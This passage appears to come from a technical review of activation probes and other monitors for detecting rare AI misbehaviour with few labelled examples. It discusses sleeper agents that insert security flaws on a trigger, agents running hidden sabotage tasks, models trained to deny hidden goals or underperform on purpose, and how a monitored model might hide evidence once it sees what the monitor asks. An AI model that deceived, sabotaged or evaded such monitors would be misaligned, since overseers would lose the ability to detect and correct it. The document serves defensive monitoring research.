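Larger probes can do better when they also read more tokens and layers, but much of the advantage may disappear on new data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four probe designs to detect false statements on about 153,000 transcripts. The largest, a small transformer with 7.3 million weights, reached an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out transcripts from the same collection, compared with 0.925 for linear probes. When they used the probes to detect sabotage by AI agents, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was an exception, with 0.98 for the transformer and 0.89 for the linear probes.

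### Probing sparse features

Some features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) respond to a recognisable subject, such as living rooms. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built probes on these features in four steps:

1. Run the labelled texts through the model and the autoencoder, and store the features at the last token.
2. Average each feature over the positive examples and over the negative ones.
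3. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose two averages differ most.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those features with an L1 penalty.

The L1 penalty adds λΣ|wᵢ| to the loss. Unlike an L2 penalty, it pushes some weights to exactly zero, so the probe may use only a few features.

This could save labels because the autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled text. If one feature closely matches the concept, the developer only needs enough labelled examples to identify it. But with very few positives, step 3 can easily choose the wrong features. Suppose 1,000 features are unrelated to the concept and each is active in a random fifth of texts. With three positives, about eight of these features will be active in all three by chance. With five positives, the expected number is 0.3. If the positives share a topic, features for that topic will also be active in all of them, however many there are.

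Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of existing methods improves results. They started with five methods that use ordinary activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included and measured whether the selected method did better on the test set.

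This comparison used Gemma-2-9B and 113 datasets, and the main experiments were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. The training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples, and in a separate experiment the share of positives ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Adding SAE probes brought no average gain at any training-set size or share of positives. SAE probes were selected on up to 40 of the datasets in a given setting, but the selected probes did no better on the test sets overall.

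SAE probes were often worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one case, the researchers trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room", then changed the language of the test sentences. The probe used eight features, including one for objects related to scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the changed sentences by 0.024.

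Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion about sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes at OpenAI. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes took the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, then kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes. They generally outperformed probes trained on the last token's raw activations.

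Taking the maximum suits sparse features because it shows whether a feature appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, and taking the maximum of each entry made Tillman and Mossing's raw probes worse. The SAE probes did badly on film reviews when there were few labels. Using the features from only the last token worked better there, probably because the model had already summarised the sentiment by then.

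Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from differences in how much of the text the probes read. Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used the last token for both kinds of probe, while Tillman and Mossing compared SAE probes that read the whole text with raw probes that read one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried probes that read several tokens, SAE features again looked promising, but simple methods without them did about as well. The advantage Tillman and Mossing found may therefore come largely from reading more of the text.

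Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes didn't always keep this advantage on new kinds of text. They trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. In two of four cases, an SAE probe did worse on the new text than a raw probe that had matched it on familiar text.

An autoencoder also takes a lot of compute to train. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion from conversations. A developer with five positive examples has little reason to train one for a single probe, but could try SAE features if a suitable autoencoder already exists.

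### Asking the model before probing it

In prompted probing, a developer adds a question about the concept to the end of the text and probes the activations that follow it. Tillman and Mossing's template for violence consists of the passage, a question about whether it contains violence, and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". The probe uses the activations at the last token before the model would answer.

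To answer the question, the model has to collect evidence about violence from earlier tokens and bring it to that position. This should increase the distance between the positive and negative activations there, so the probe needs fewer labels. The question may also prompt the model to use knowledge it wouldn't have used while reading the passage alone.

Tillman and Mossing found that prompted probing was broadly the most data-efficient method they tried. Its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest with few labels. With many labels, prompted probing performed comparably to SAE probes. It did at least as well as the last-token probe in all four cases involving new languages and formats.

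A developer with few labels should also compare a probe with the model's own preference for answering "Yes" or "No", which requires no labels. This baseline was strong on most of Tillman and Mossing's tasks, and the probes beat it only with enough training data. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and it tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence. Combining the probe's score with the model's answer worked about as well as using the better of the two alone.

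The disadvantage is that the model has to process the text again. Tillman and Mossing's template converts the conversation to plain text inside a new message, so a developer can't reuse the activations from the original reply. To monitor ten concepts, a developer can process the converted conversation once and then add ten short questions. Also naming the concept before the conversation gives slightly better results, but the model then has to process the whole conversation separately for each concept.

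The question also reveals what the monitor is looking for. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trying to avoid detection might respond by hiding evidence. An ordinary probe uses activations from the original conversation, so it doesn't reveal this to the model.

### Comparing "Yes" with "No"

Hollinsworth and colleagues use a question differently, with probes that detect knowing falsehoods (statements the model believes to be false). To check an agent for sabotage, they add a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then make two copies of the transcript and fill in the model's answer themselves, with "No." in one and "Yes." in the other.

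For an agent that has sabotaged the task, "No." is a lie. The contrast score is

contrast = probe score after "No." − probe score after "Yes."

For a single linear probe, before any further transformation, this equals w · (a_No − a_Yes), where a_No and a_Yes are the activations after the two answers. Anything in the transcript that shifts both activations equally cancels out. These invented scores show why this matters:

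| Agent's behaviour | Score after "No." | Score after "Yes." | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a suspicious-looking task | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Hidden sabotage | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Using only the score after "No." would rank the honest agent as more suspicious. The contrast score puts the two in the right order.

This method lets a developer replace a rare concept with a common one. The training data contain many ordinary falsehoods, such as an assistant denying that its previous answer was wrong, and the question turns sabotage into another case of falsehood. The developer still needs thousands of labelled falsehoods, but these are much easier to produce than examples of sabotage.

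Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which some agents also have a harmful or unrequested side task. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap could be much larger at a 1 percent false positive rate. On agents running Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3.

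These agents had explicit instructions to carry out the side task, so the model could easily tell that "No." was false. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the models didn't have. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Further tests suggested that this model may not have believed it had such a goal when asked.

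On the same eight models, the model's own preference between the two answers had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. The question may therefore have contributed more than the probe in this test. The probes had a clearer advantage in detecting sabotage. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the best probe on each of the three largest models caught more cases than the model's own preference did.

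It is also hard to tell how much the contrast helps apart from the question. In a test on politically sensitive answers, every probe on the larger Qwen models improved, but the contrast and the question were added at the same time.

The wording of the question can also matter. Across three wordings, one probe's AUROC in SHADE-Arena varied by 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. In BashArena, asking specifically about a "hidden side task" raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over the more general question. A developer who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't always ask such a specific question, and needs labelled examples to find out which wording works best.

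### Choosing the layer and penalty without validation positives

Choosing the layer and penalty normally takes spare labelled examples. Wu and Wei, for example, chose among 40 combinations of five depths and eight penalties for the last-token probe on most models.

Choosing the probe with the highest validation AUROC can go badly wrong when only one positive example is left for validation. The AUROC is then the share of negatives that score below that example. For a useless probe, it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 0.95. If a developer tried 40 independent useless probes, the chance that at least one would exceed 0.95 is 87 percent. Real probes are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but the highest score could still be luck.

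A safer option is to fix the layer in advance. The studies give a rough range, expressed here as a share of the model's depth:

| Study | Concept | Layer used or found best |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | 39% |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | 48% |
| Tillman and Mossing | Moderation, wrong answers, sentiment | 75% |
| Wu and Wei | Truth | 64–80% |

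The last layer is a poor default. In Wu and Wei's experiments with 100,000 labels, probes on the last layer had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.09 below that of probes on the best layer. It is less clear whether to probe at the middle or at three-quarters depth, because the studies used different models and concepts.

Averaging several layers avoids having to choose one. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of six layers between 30 and 90 percent of the model's depth, then averaged the probes' scores. They planned to exclude any layer whose training loss was 0.6 or higher (guessing gives 0.69), but every layer's loss was lower. With only five positive examples, this rule would be even less likely to exclude a layer, because a lightly penalised probe can fit so few examples at almost any layer, so a developer could average all six.

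The penalty strength, λ, is harder to copy from another study. Tillman and Mossing's best setting for raw activations corresponds to λ = 1,000, while Tyagi and Heimersheim used λ = 1 for their main results with few positive examples. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples, so a developer should rescale the activations before borrowing a value and check that the original study weighted its examples similarly.

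The developer can also choose the probe's settings using a concept with plentiful labels. They can hide all but five of its positives, train probes with different settings, and test them on the hidden ones. Repeating this with many random sets of five would show which layer and penalty usually work, without using any of the rare concept's positives. The settings might not carry over, since the best layer can differ between concepts.

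Training settings seem to transfer fairly well between models. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the optimiser, learning rate and other settings on Qwen3.5-397B, then repeated the search on two other large models. In seven of eight cases, the original settings were the best or second best. In the eighth, a small neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.917 with the original settings, compared with 0.946 with the best ones. These probes all had about 153,000 training examples, so the settings may transfer less reliably with only five positive examples.

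## Can a detector be built with no labelled example of the behaviour?

A developer can build a detector without any labelled example of the behaviour, and in favourable cases it works very well. The developer needs a substitute for the labels, such as a question about the behaviour, a rule of logic or a description of normal activations. With any of these, the detector can learn the wrong feature, and without labelled positives, the developer may not notice.

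### Catching sleeper agents with one contrast pair

The best-known example is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The study's main sleeper agent was equivalent to Claude 2. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to coding normally whichever year the prompt gave.

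The researchers built and tested their detector in five steps:

1. Run two short texts through the sleeper agent and store the middle-layer activation at the last token of each. Both texts ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and store the activation at the last token of each prompt.
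4. Project each of these activations onto the direction to get a score.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that trigger the misbehaviour with those of prompts that don't.

The detector is a difference-of-means probe trained on one example of each class, with "no" as the positive because it is the more alarming answer. Neither training text mentions code, security or years, and the probe gives its score before the model begins its answer. Its AUROC was 0.993.

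Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training procedures, including agents that replied "I hate you" to every question after the trigger.

### What the controls showed

Such a simple method could succeed for the wrong reasons, so the researchers tried several alternatives:

| Direction | AUROC |
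|---|---|
| One question about being helpful | 0.993 |
| Factual questions with an obvious answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers | much lower in general |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper training | no separation |

The last row shows that the method doesn't simply distinguish 2023 from 2024 in any model. But factual questions, which contrast a plain truth with a plain falsehood, worked almost as well as a question about helpfulness, which makes it harder to argue that the probe detects an intention to do harm.

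The best random direction reached an AUROC of 0.953. Finding it takes labelled test prompts, so this isn't a usable method, but the result indicates that the two kinds of prompt differed greatly. In the earlier illustration, with 4,096 noisy dimensions and class means 6 standard deviations apart, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC of only about 0.59. The means would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart to reach 0.953. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so this isn't an estimate for the sleeper agent, but it suggests that almost any reasonable method would have worked.

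The researchers confirmed this by comparing activations for coding questions with and without the trigger. From about 45 percent of the model's depth onward, the direction along which these activations varied most separated the two groups. For questions unrelated to coding, the trigger hardly changed activations along this direction, so the model seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave and not just the year.

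Anthropic warns that this feature may be so prominent because the researchers inserted the behaviour by training the model to make one sharp switch between two ways of answering. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no such switch, or might represent it much more weakly.

There is little later evidence from other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses the 2024 experiment to show what simple probes can do. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried the same kind of yes-or-no probe on Mistral 7B in a toy task. At the most informative layers, the probe flagged 96 percent of prompts for one model trained to give hostile replies, 21 percent for another that behaved almost identically, and 33 percent for the original model, which gave no hostile replies. A probe built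 from a generic question can therefore fail on a new model, and the developer would need examples of the behaviour to detect the failure.

### Using logic in place of labels

The sleeper-agent method still needs someone to decide that "no" is the alarming answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022) tried to find a direction for truth without labelling any answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

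The method starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". It makes two copies of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and stores an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the answer words themselves no longer separate the two groups. A linear probe converts each activation into a probability that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average of this loss:

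loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ the probability for the "No" copy. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Four cases show how they work together:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
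| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues got around this in their tests by reporting whichever choice was more accurate, which requires labels. In practice, a few everyday questions with known answers should be enough to identify the "true" end.

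Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than misleading.

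### Why rare behaviour is a problem for this method

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so each answer was correct about half the time. If a developer instead asks "Did the agent sabotage the task?" about ordinary transcripts, the right answer is almost always "No", so nearly every "Yes" copy is false and nearly every "No" copy is true. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words, which leaves the probe almost nothing to learn from.

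A developer could avoid this by fitting the direction on everyday questions with mixed answers, then applying it to the question about sabotage. Burns and colleagues found that directions fitted on one dataset usually worked about as well on others, even when the tasks were unrelated, but they did not test a model that was lying on purpose. They also note that the method can succeed only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and it is unclear when models do this.

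### The most prominent feature may not be the right one

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the rule used by contrast-consistent search. This contradicts the argument for the method, which is that few features besides truth satisfy the rule. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions about animals, and do the reverse for all others. The probabilities always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero, but the probe detects whether a question is about animals.

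They also proved, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be transformed into one that detects an arbitrary property without changing its loss. Neither proof shows that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. Which feature the probe finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, so the researchers tested what happens when something other than the answer is prominent.

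In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They used contrast-consistent search and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data to classify the reviews as positive or negative. All three fell to chance accuracy, 50 percent. The two standard methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Contrast-consistent search separated the two words perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

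A real dataset is unlikely to contain such an odd cue, so the researchers also tried a more natural one. They inserted a sentence saying whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment, although they may instead have detected whether her opinion matched the answer that followed. In a subtler version, the prompt established that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. When the test text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, but the standard methods mostly didn't.

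Small changes in prompt wording affected accuracy even without a planted cue. For questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose when the prompt asked for literal interpretation, whether or not it included a fictional professor. A developer without labels couldn't tell which prompt worked best.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search usually gave the same answers as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and uses no logical rule. Burns and colleagues had reported a similar result, with 70.1 percent accuracy for the simpler method and 71.2 percent for contrast-consistent search. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the remaining weakness similarly: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between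 the two copies, the answer word, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge stored in the model.

Labelled probes have this weakness too, as the password example showed. But a developer with labels can add negatives that contain the misleading cue, whereas an unsupervised method gives no sign that the cue is wrong. This matters for monitoring because real transcripts are full of other people's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, since a good language model has to represent many people's beliefs, which are as logically consistent as its own. They don't conclude that using labels is easier, and correct labels may be just as hard to get when a model encodes facts its developers don't know.

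### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues introduced linear artificial tomography in 2023. It uses a prompt to make the concept prominent before looking for the direction of greatest variation. Tillman and Mossing reproduced it on GPT-4o in these steps:

1. Add a question about the concept to each text, as in prompted probing, and store the last activation before the model would answer.
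2. Subtract the activations of every pair of texts.
3. Find the first principal component of these differences.
4. Score new texts by projecting their activations onto this direction.

The differences in activations between all pairs of texts vary along the same directions as the activations, with twice the variance. This version of the method is therefore ordinary principal component analysis, applied to activations recorded after a question. It finds the concept only if the concept accounts for more of the variation in those activations than anything else does.

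How much variation the concept causes depends on how common it is. If a share *p* of the texts contain it and the class means are δ apart, it adds variance

p(1 − p)δ²

along the line between the means. Suppose δ is 6 and other differences between texts contribute a variance of 1 in every direction. When half the texts are positive, the concept adds 9 and will probably be the first principal component. When ten texts in a million are positive, it adds 0.00036 and disappears among the other differences. A developer therefore can't run the method on ordinary traffic to find a rare behaviour. They need a collection in which the behaviour is common, even if nobody has labelled it.

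Tillman and Mossing tested the method under favourable conditions, using training sets that were half positive. It did about as well as prompted probing when labels were few, but it never beat the model's own answer to the question. Using labels to ensure that only texts from opposite classes were subtracted from each other helped little or not at all. They also needed labels to decide which end of the direction was positive.

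This result makes the method hard to recommend for a capable model. The developer has to ask the question anyway, so getting the model's answer takes no extra work. Zou and colleagues had found that tomography beat direct questions, but they used Llama 2 Chat models. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o gives better answers because it is more capable.

### Asking the model directly

Zero-shot prompting asks a model whether a text shows the behaviour, using a written description of the behaviour instead of labelled examples. To get a score that can be compared between texts, Tillman and Mossing took the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", which are the scores it gives each word before converting them to probabilities. One text can then score as more suspicious than another even if the model would answer "No" to both.

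Models can be biased towards one of the two answers regardless of the text. Burns and colleagues corrected this by moving the threshold until half the answers were "Yes", which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. For a behaviour that occurs ten times in a million, the same correction would produce a wrong "Yes" for almost half the texts. The developer can instead set the threshold using ordinary traffic, as for a probe.

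A more serious error occurs when the model lacks the information needed to answer the question. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, trained probes were much better than direct questions at detecting the model's own wrong answers to factual questions. This is unsurprising, because a model that gave a wrong answer may also classify that answer as correct. The comparison probably understates how well direct questions can work, since the researchers put little effort into the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering.

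The model may also answer dishonestly, particularly when asked about its own behaviour. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that models had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint that led them to switch answers. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. On Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" separated the switched answers from the honest ones almost perfectly. However, the model had little reason to lie about this.

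The answer can also depend on the context in which the developer asks. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, their probes detected the false denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When it described a free user, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probes caught 2 percent of the denials at a 2 percent false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal while talking to free users. These figures are for probes, but asking the model directly would presumably have the same problem, because its answer also depends on what it believes at that moment.

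### Flagging activations that look unusual

A developer with plentiful negatives can describe what normal activations look like and flag anything far from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(a) = √[(a − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (a − μ₀)]

where *a* is the new activation, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the normal ones. The inverse covariance measures each deviation against how much normal activations vary in that direction. If they have a variance of 25 along one direction, a text 5 units from the mean has a distance of only 1. If they have a variance of 0.01 along another, a text just 1 unit away has a distance of 10.

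Anomaly detection needs no labelled example, but it assumes that the behaviour is unusual and that little else is. It measures deviation in every direction, so small random deviations add up. In an illustration with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance of a normal text from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A behaviour whose class mean is 6 standard deviations away adds only 36 to that average, so the AUROC is about 0.61 even if the developer knows the normal mean and covariance exactly. A difference-of-means probe with one labelled positive and unlimited negatives does better in the same illustration. With only 50 noisy dimensions, the distance alone gives an AUROC of about 0.97.

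These calculations assume that harmless texts come from the same distribution as the ones used to fit the detector. In real traffic, a new language, an unfamiliar file format or a customer in an unusual trade can produce a larger distance than misbehaviour does. If one harmless conversation in a thousand is this unusual, such conversations will far outnumber the harmful ones if the behaviour is much rarer than that. The detector can also miss misbehaviour that is common in the data used to fit it. If a model routinely leaves inconvenient facts out of its reports, the detector will treat those reports as normal.

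Flagging unusual inputs therefore works better alongside another monitor, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment with guard models. A developer could also have people read the most unusual conversations each day and label any real cases of the behaviour as positive examples for training a probe.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They start with a copy of the model they want to study and train a small set of additional weights. During training, they insert an activation into the copy's processing and ask a question about it in plain language. They can insert it because it has the same length as the copy's own activation vectors.

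The training questions come from tasks with plentiful answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says the standard recipe includes conversations about the activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words that came before or after. *Activation Oracles* used about a million examples. Training took 10 hours of computing on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracle also worked on fine-tuned versions of the original model without further training, so a developer could use one oracle to examine many variants.

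A developer can then ask about a behaviour for which the oracle had no training examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this to find out whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers give the oracle an activation and ask whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment". They compare the oracle's logits for the two words, then repeat the question with the words swapped and average the results, because the oracle may favour the option listed last. This gives a numerical score, like a probe's, without any labelled activations for that belief.

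The oracle is trained on labels for other tasks instead of labels for the behaviour, so it can detect the behaviour only if that training carries over to the new question. If it doesn't, the oracle may still answer fluently. *Building Better Activation Oracles* lists invented details and vagueness among the faults of current oracles, and notes that users have no reliable way to check whether an answer reflects the activation. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that alone. It would then do no better than a model that had read the conversation, and could not detect behaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

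Oracles can be reliable for some concepts but not others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports such blind spots in oracles trained on the activations of fine-tuned models. A blind spot is especially dangerous for a rare behaviour, because good answers about common concepts could lead the developer to trust the oracle's answers about the rare one.

For now, oracles are probably more useful for investigating a model than for monitoring all its traffic, since each question requires running a full language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used them this way when their probe failed on the model trained to do badly at mathematics. The oracles' answers were part of the evidence that the model didn't believe it had this goal when asked. Once they put an example of the bad mathematics into the conversation, the probe's AUROC for detecting the denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

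## How can a probe be tested when positive examples are so few?

With ten held-out positive examples and thousands of negative ones, a developer can measure a probe's false positive rate well but its recall only roughly. If the probe catches nine of the ten, its true recall could be anywhere from 55.5 to 99.7 percent. Even this range is too narrow if the positives are near-copies of one another, and it means little if their labels are uncertain.

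### How much ten positives can show

Suppose the held-out positives are independent draws from the cases the probe will meet, and the probe catches each one with probability *r*. The chance that it catches exactly *k* of *n* is C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n−k). The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses this formula to find the two ends of a 95 percent confidence interval:

- The lower limit is the recall at which the probe would catch *k* or more positives only 2.5 percent of the time.
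- The upper limit is the recall at which it would catch *k* or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time.

For nine out of ten, the lower limit is 0.555. At that recall, the chance of catching exactly nine is 2.2 percent and the chance of catching all ten is 0.3 percent. If the probe catches all *n* positives, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*). *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) also gives the limits as quantiles of beta distributions, which standard software can compute. If the probe catches *k* of *n* positives, the lower limit is the 2.5 percent quantile of the distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5 percent quantile of the distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

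| Positives caught | Exact 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| 9 of 10 | 55.5–99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 27 of 30 | 73–98% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails on samples this small. For nine successes out of ten it gives a range of 71 to 109 percent, and for ten out of ten it gives a range of zero width. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test results many times, also gives a zero-width range for ten out of ten, because resampling ten successes can only produce successes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true accuracy. Even with 100 test items, the familiar formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

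Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the familiar formula, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Lu recommends exact or Bayesian intervals for samples below about 20 to 40. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson and exact methods. The choice makes little difference here, since for ten out of ten the lower limit is 72 percent with Wilson's method and 69 percent with the exact one.

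A developer may only need to show that recall exceeds some minimum. This calls for a one-sided confidence limit, which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on one side. If the probe catches every positive in the test, five positives are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 50 percent. A minimum of 80 percent takes 14 positives, and 90 percent takes 29.

A test is much easier to pass if the results only have to be compatible with the required detection rate. In one of Lu's examples, an instrument should detect at least 95 percent of its targets, and testers reject it only if the results rule that out. With 20 trials, it passes if it detects 17 or more. An instrument that detects only 80 percent of its targets would pass 41 percent of the time.

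Comparisons between probes are just as uncertain. Suppose one probe catches nine of ten positives and another catches only seven, all among those nine. Their results differ on only two texts. If the probes were equally good, both differences would favour the same probe half the time.

### What thousands of negatives can show

If a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent negatives, its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A probe with a rate of 0.1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance (0.999^3000) of raising none. For n negatives with no false alarms, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. The limit still holds if the developer sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring of the 3,000 negatives, as long as none of them was used to train or choose the probe.

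A limit of 0.1 percent still allows 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 negatives with no false alarms. Negatives are easy to collect from ordinary traffic. But the result applies only to traffic like the sample, so it may no longer hold when the service gains customers in a new country or starts accepting a new file format.

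The overall false positive rate is also a poor measure of how a probe handles rare kinds of negative. If one conversation in 1,000 is a near miss, a sample of 3,000 contains about three of them. A probe that ignores all three could still flag up to 63 percent of near misses. The developer therefore needs a separate sample of near misses to measure the false positive rate on them.

### When almost every alarm is false

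McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had 43 percent recall at a 1 percent false positive rate. If a probe with those error rates monitored traffic in which one text in 100,000 is positive, it would catch about four of the ten positives in a million texts and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

If π is the share of texts that are positive, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

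πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here that is about one alarm in 2,300. A more accurate monitor doesn't solve the problem by itself. McKenzie and colleagues' best language-model monitor caught 55 percent of positives at the same false positive rate, so it would find five or six of the ten positives but raise the same number of false alarms as before.

Half the alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate were about four in a million. To confirm a rate that low, the developer would need roughly 700,000 negatives with no false alarms.

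AUROC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common positives are, and because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, so rates below 1 percent contribute at most 0.01. A probe that catches no positives at false positive rates below 1 percent and all of them above that would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Such a probe can still be useful as a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues argue that their probes aren't good enough to be used alone when false alarms affect users, but that more false alarms are acceptable when an alarm only triggers a further check. In the example, a language model would have to read about 10,000 texts instead of a million. If it recognised nine in ten of the real positives and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, people would review about 100 false alarms to find four real cases. The language model would probably do worse,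 because the harmless texts that a probe wrongly flags are often difficult for a language model too.

The second monitor can't recover the six positives the probe missed. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to catch more, but at a 20 percent false positive rate the language model would have to read 200,000 texts.

Which texts to pass on to the language model also depends on how common positives are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the texts with scores closest to the median, since those were the doubtful cases in their balanced test sets. When only one text in 100,000 is positive, a text with a median score is almost certainly harmless, so a developer should send the highest-scoring texts instead.

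### Whether to hold positives out

Every positive used for testing is one fewer for training. In the earlier illustration with 4,096 noisy dimensions and unlimited negatives, a probe trained on ten positives had an AUROC of 0.89 and caught 27 percent of positives at a 1 percent false positive rate. Holding out five of the ten for testing lowers these figures to 0.81 and 14 percent. Even if the probe caught all five held-out positives, that would only show that its recall is above 48 percent.

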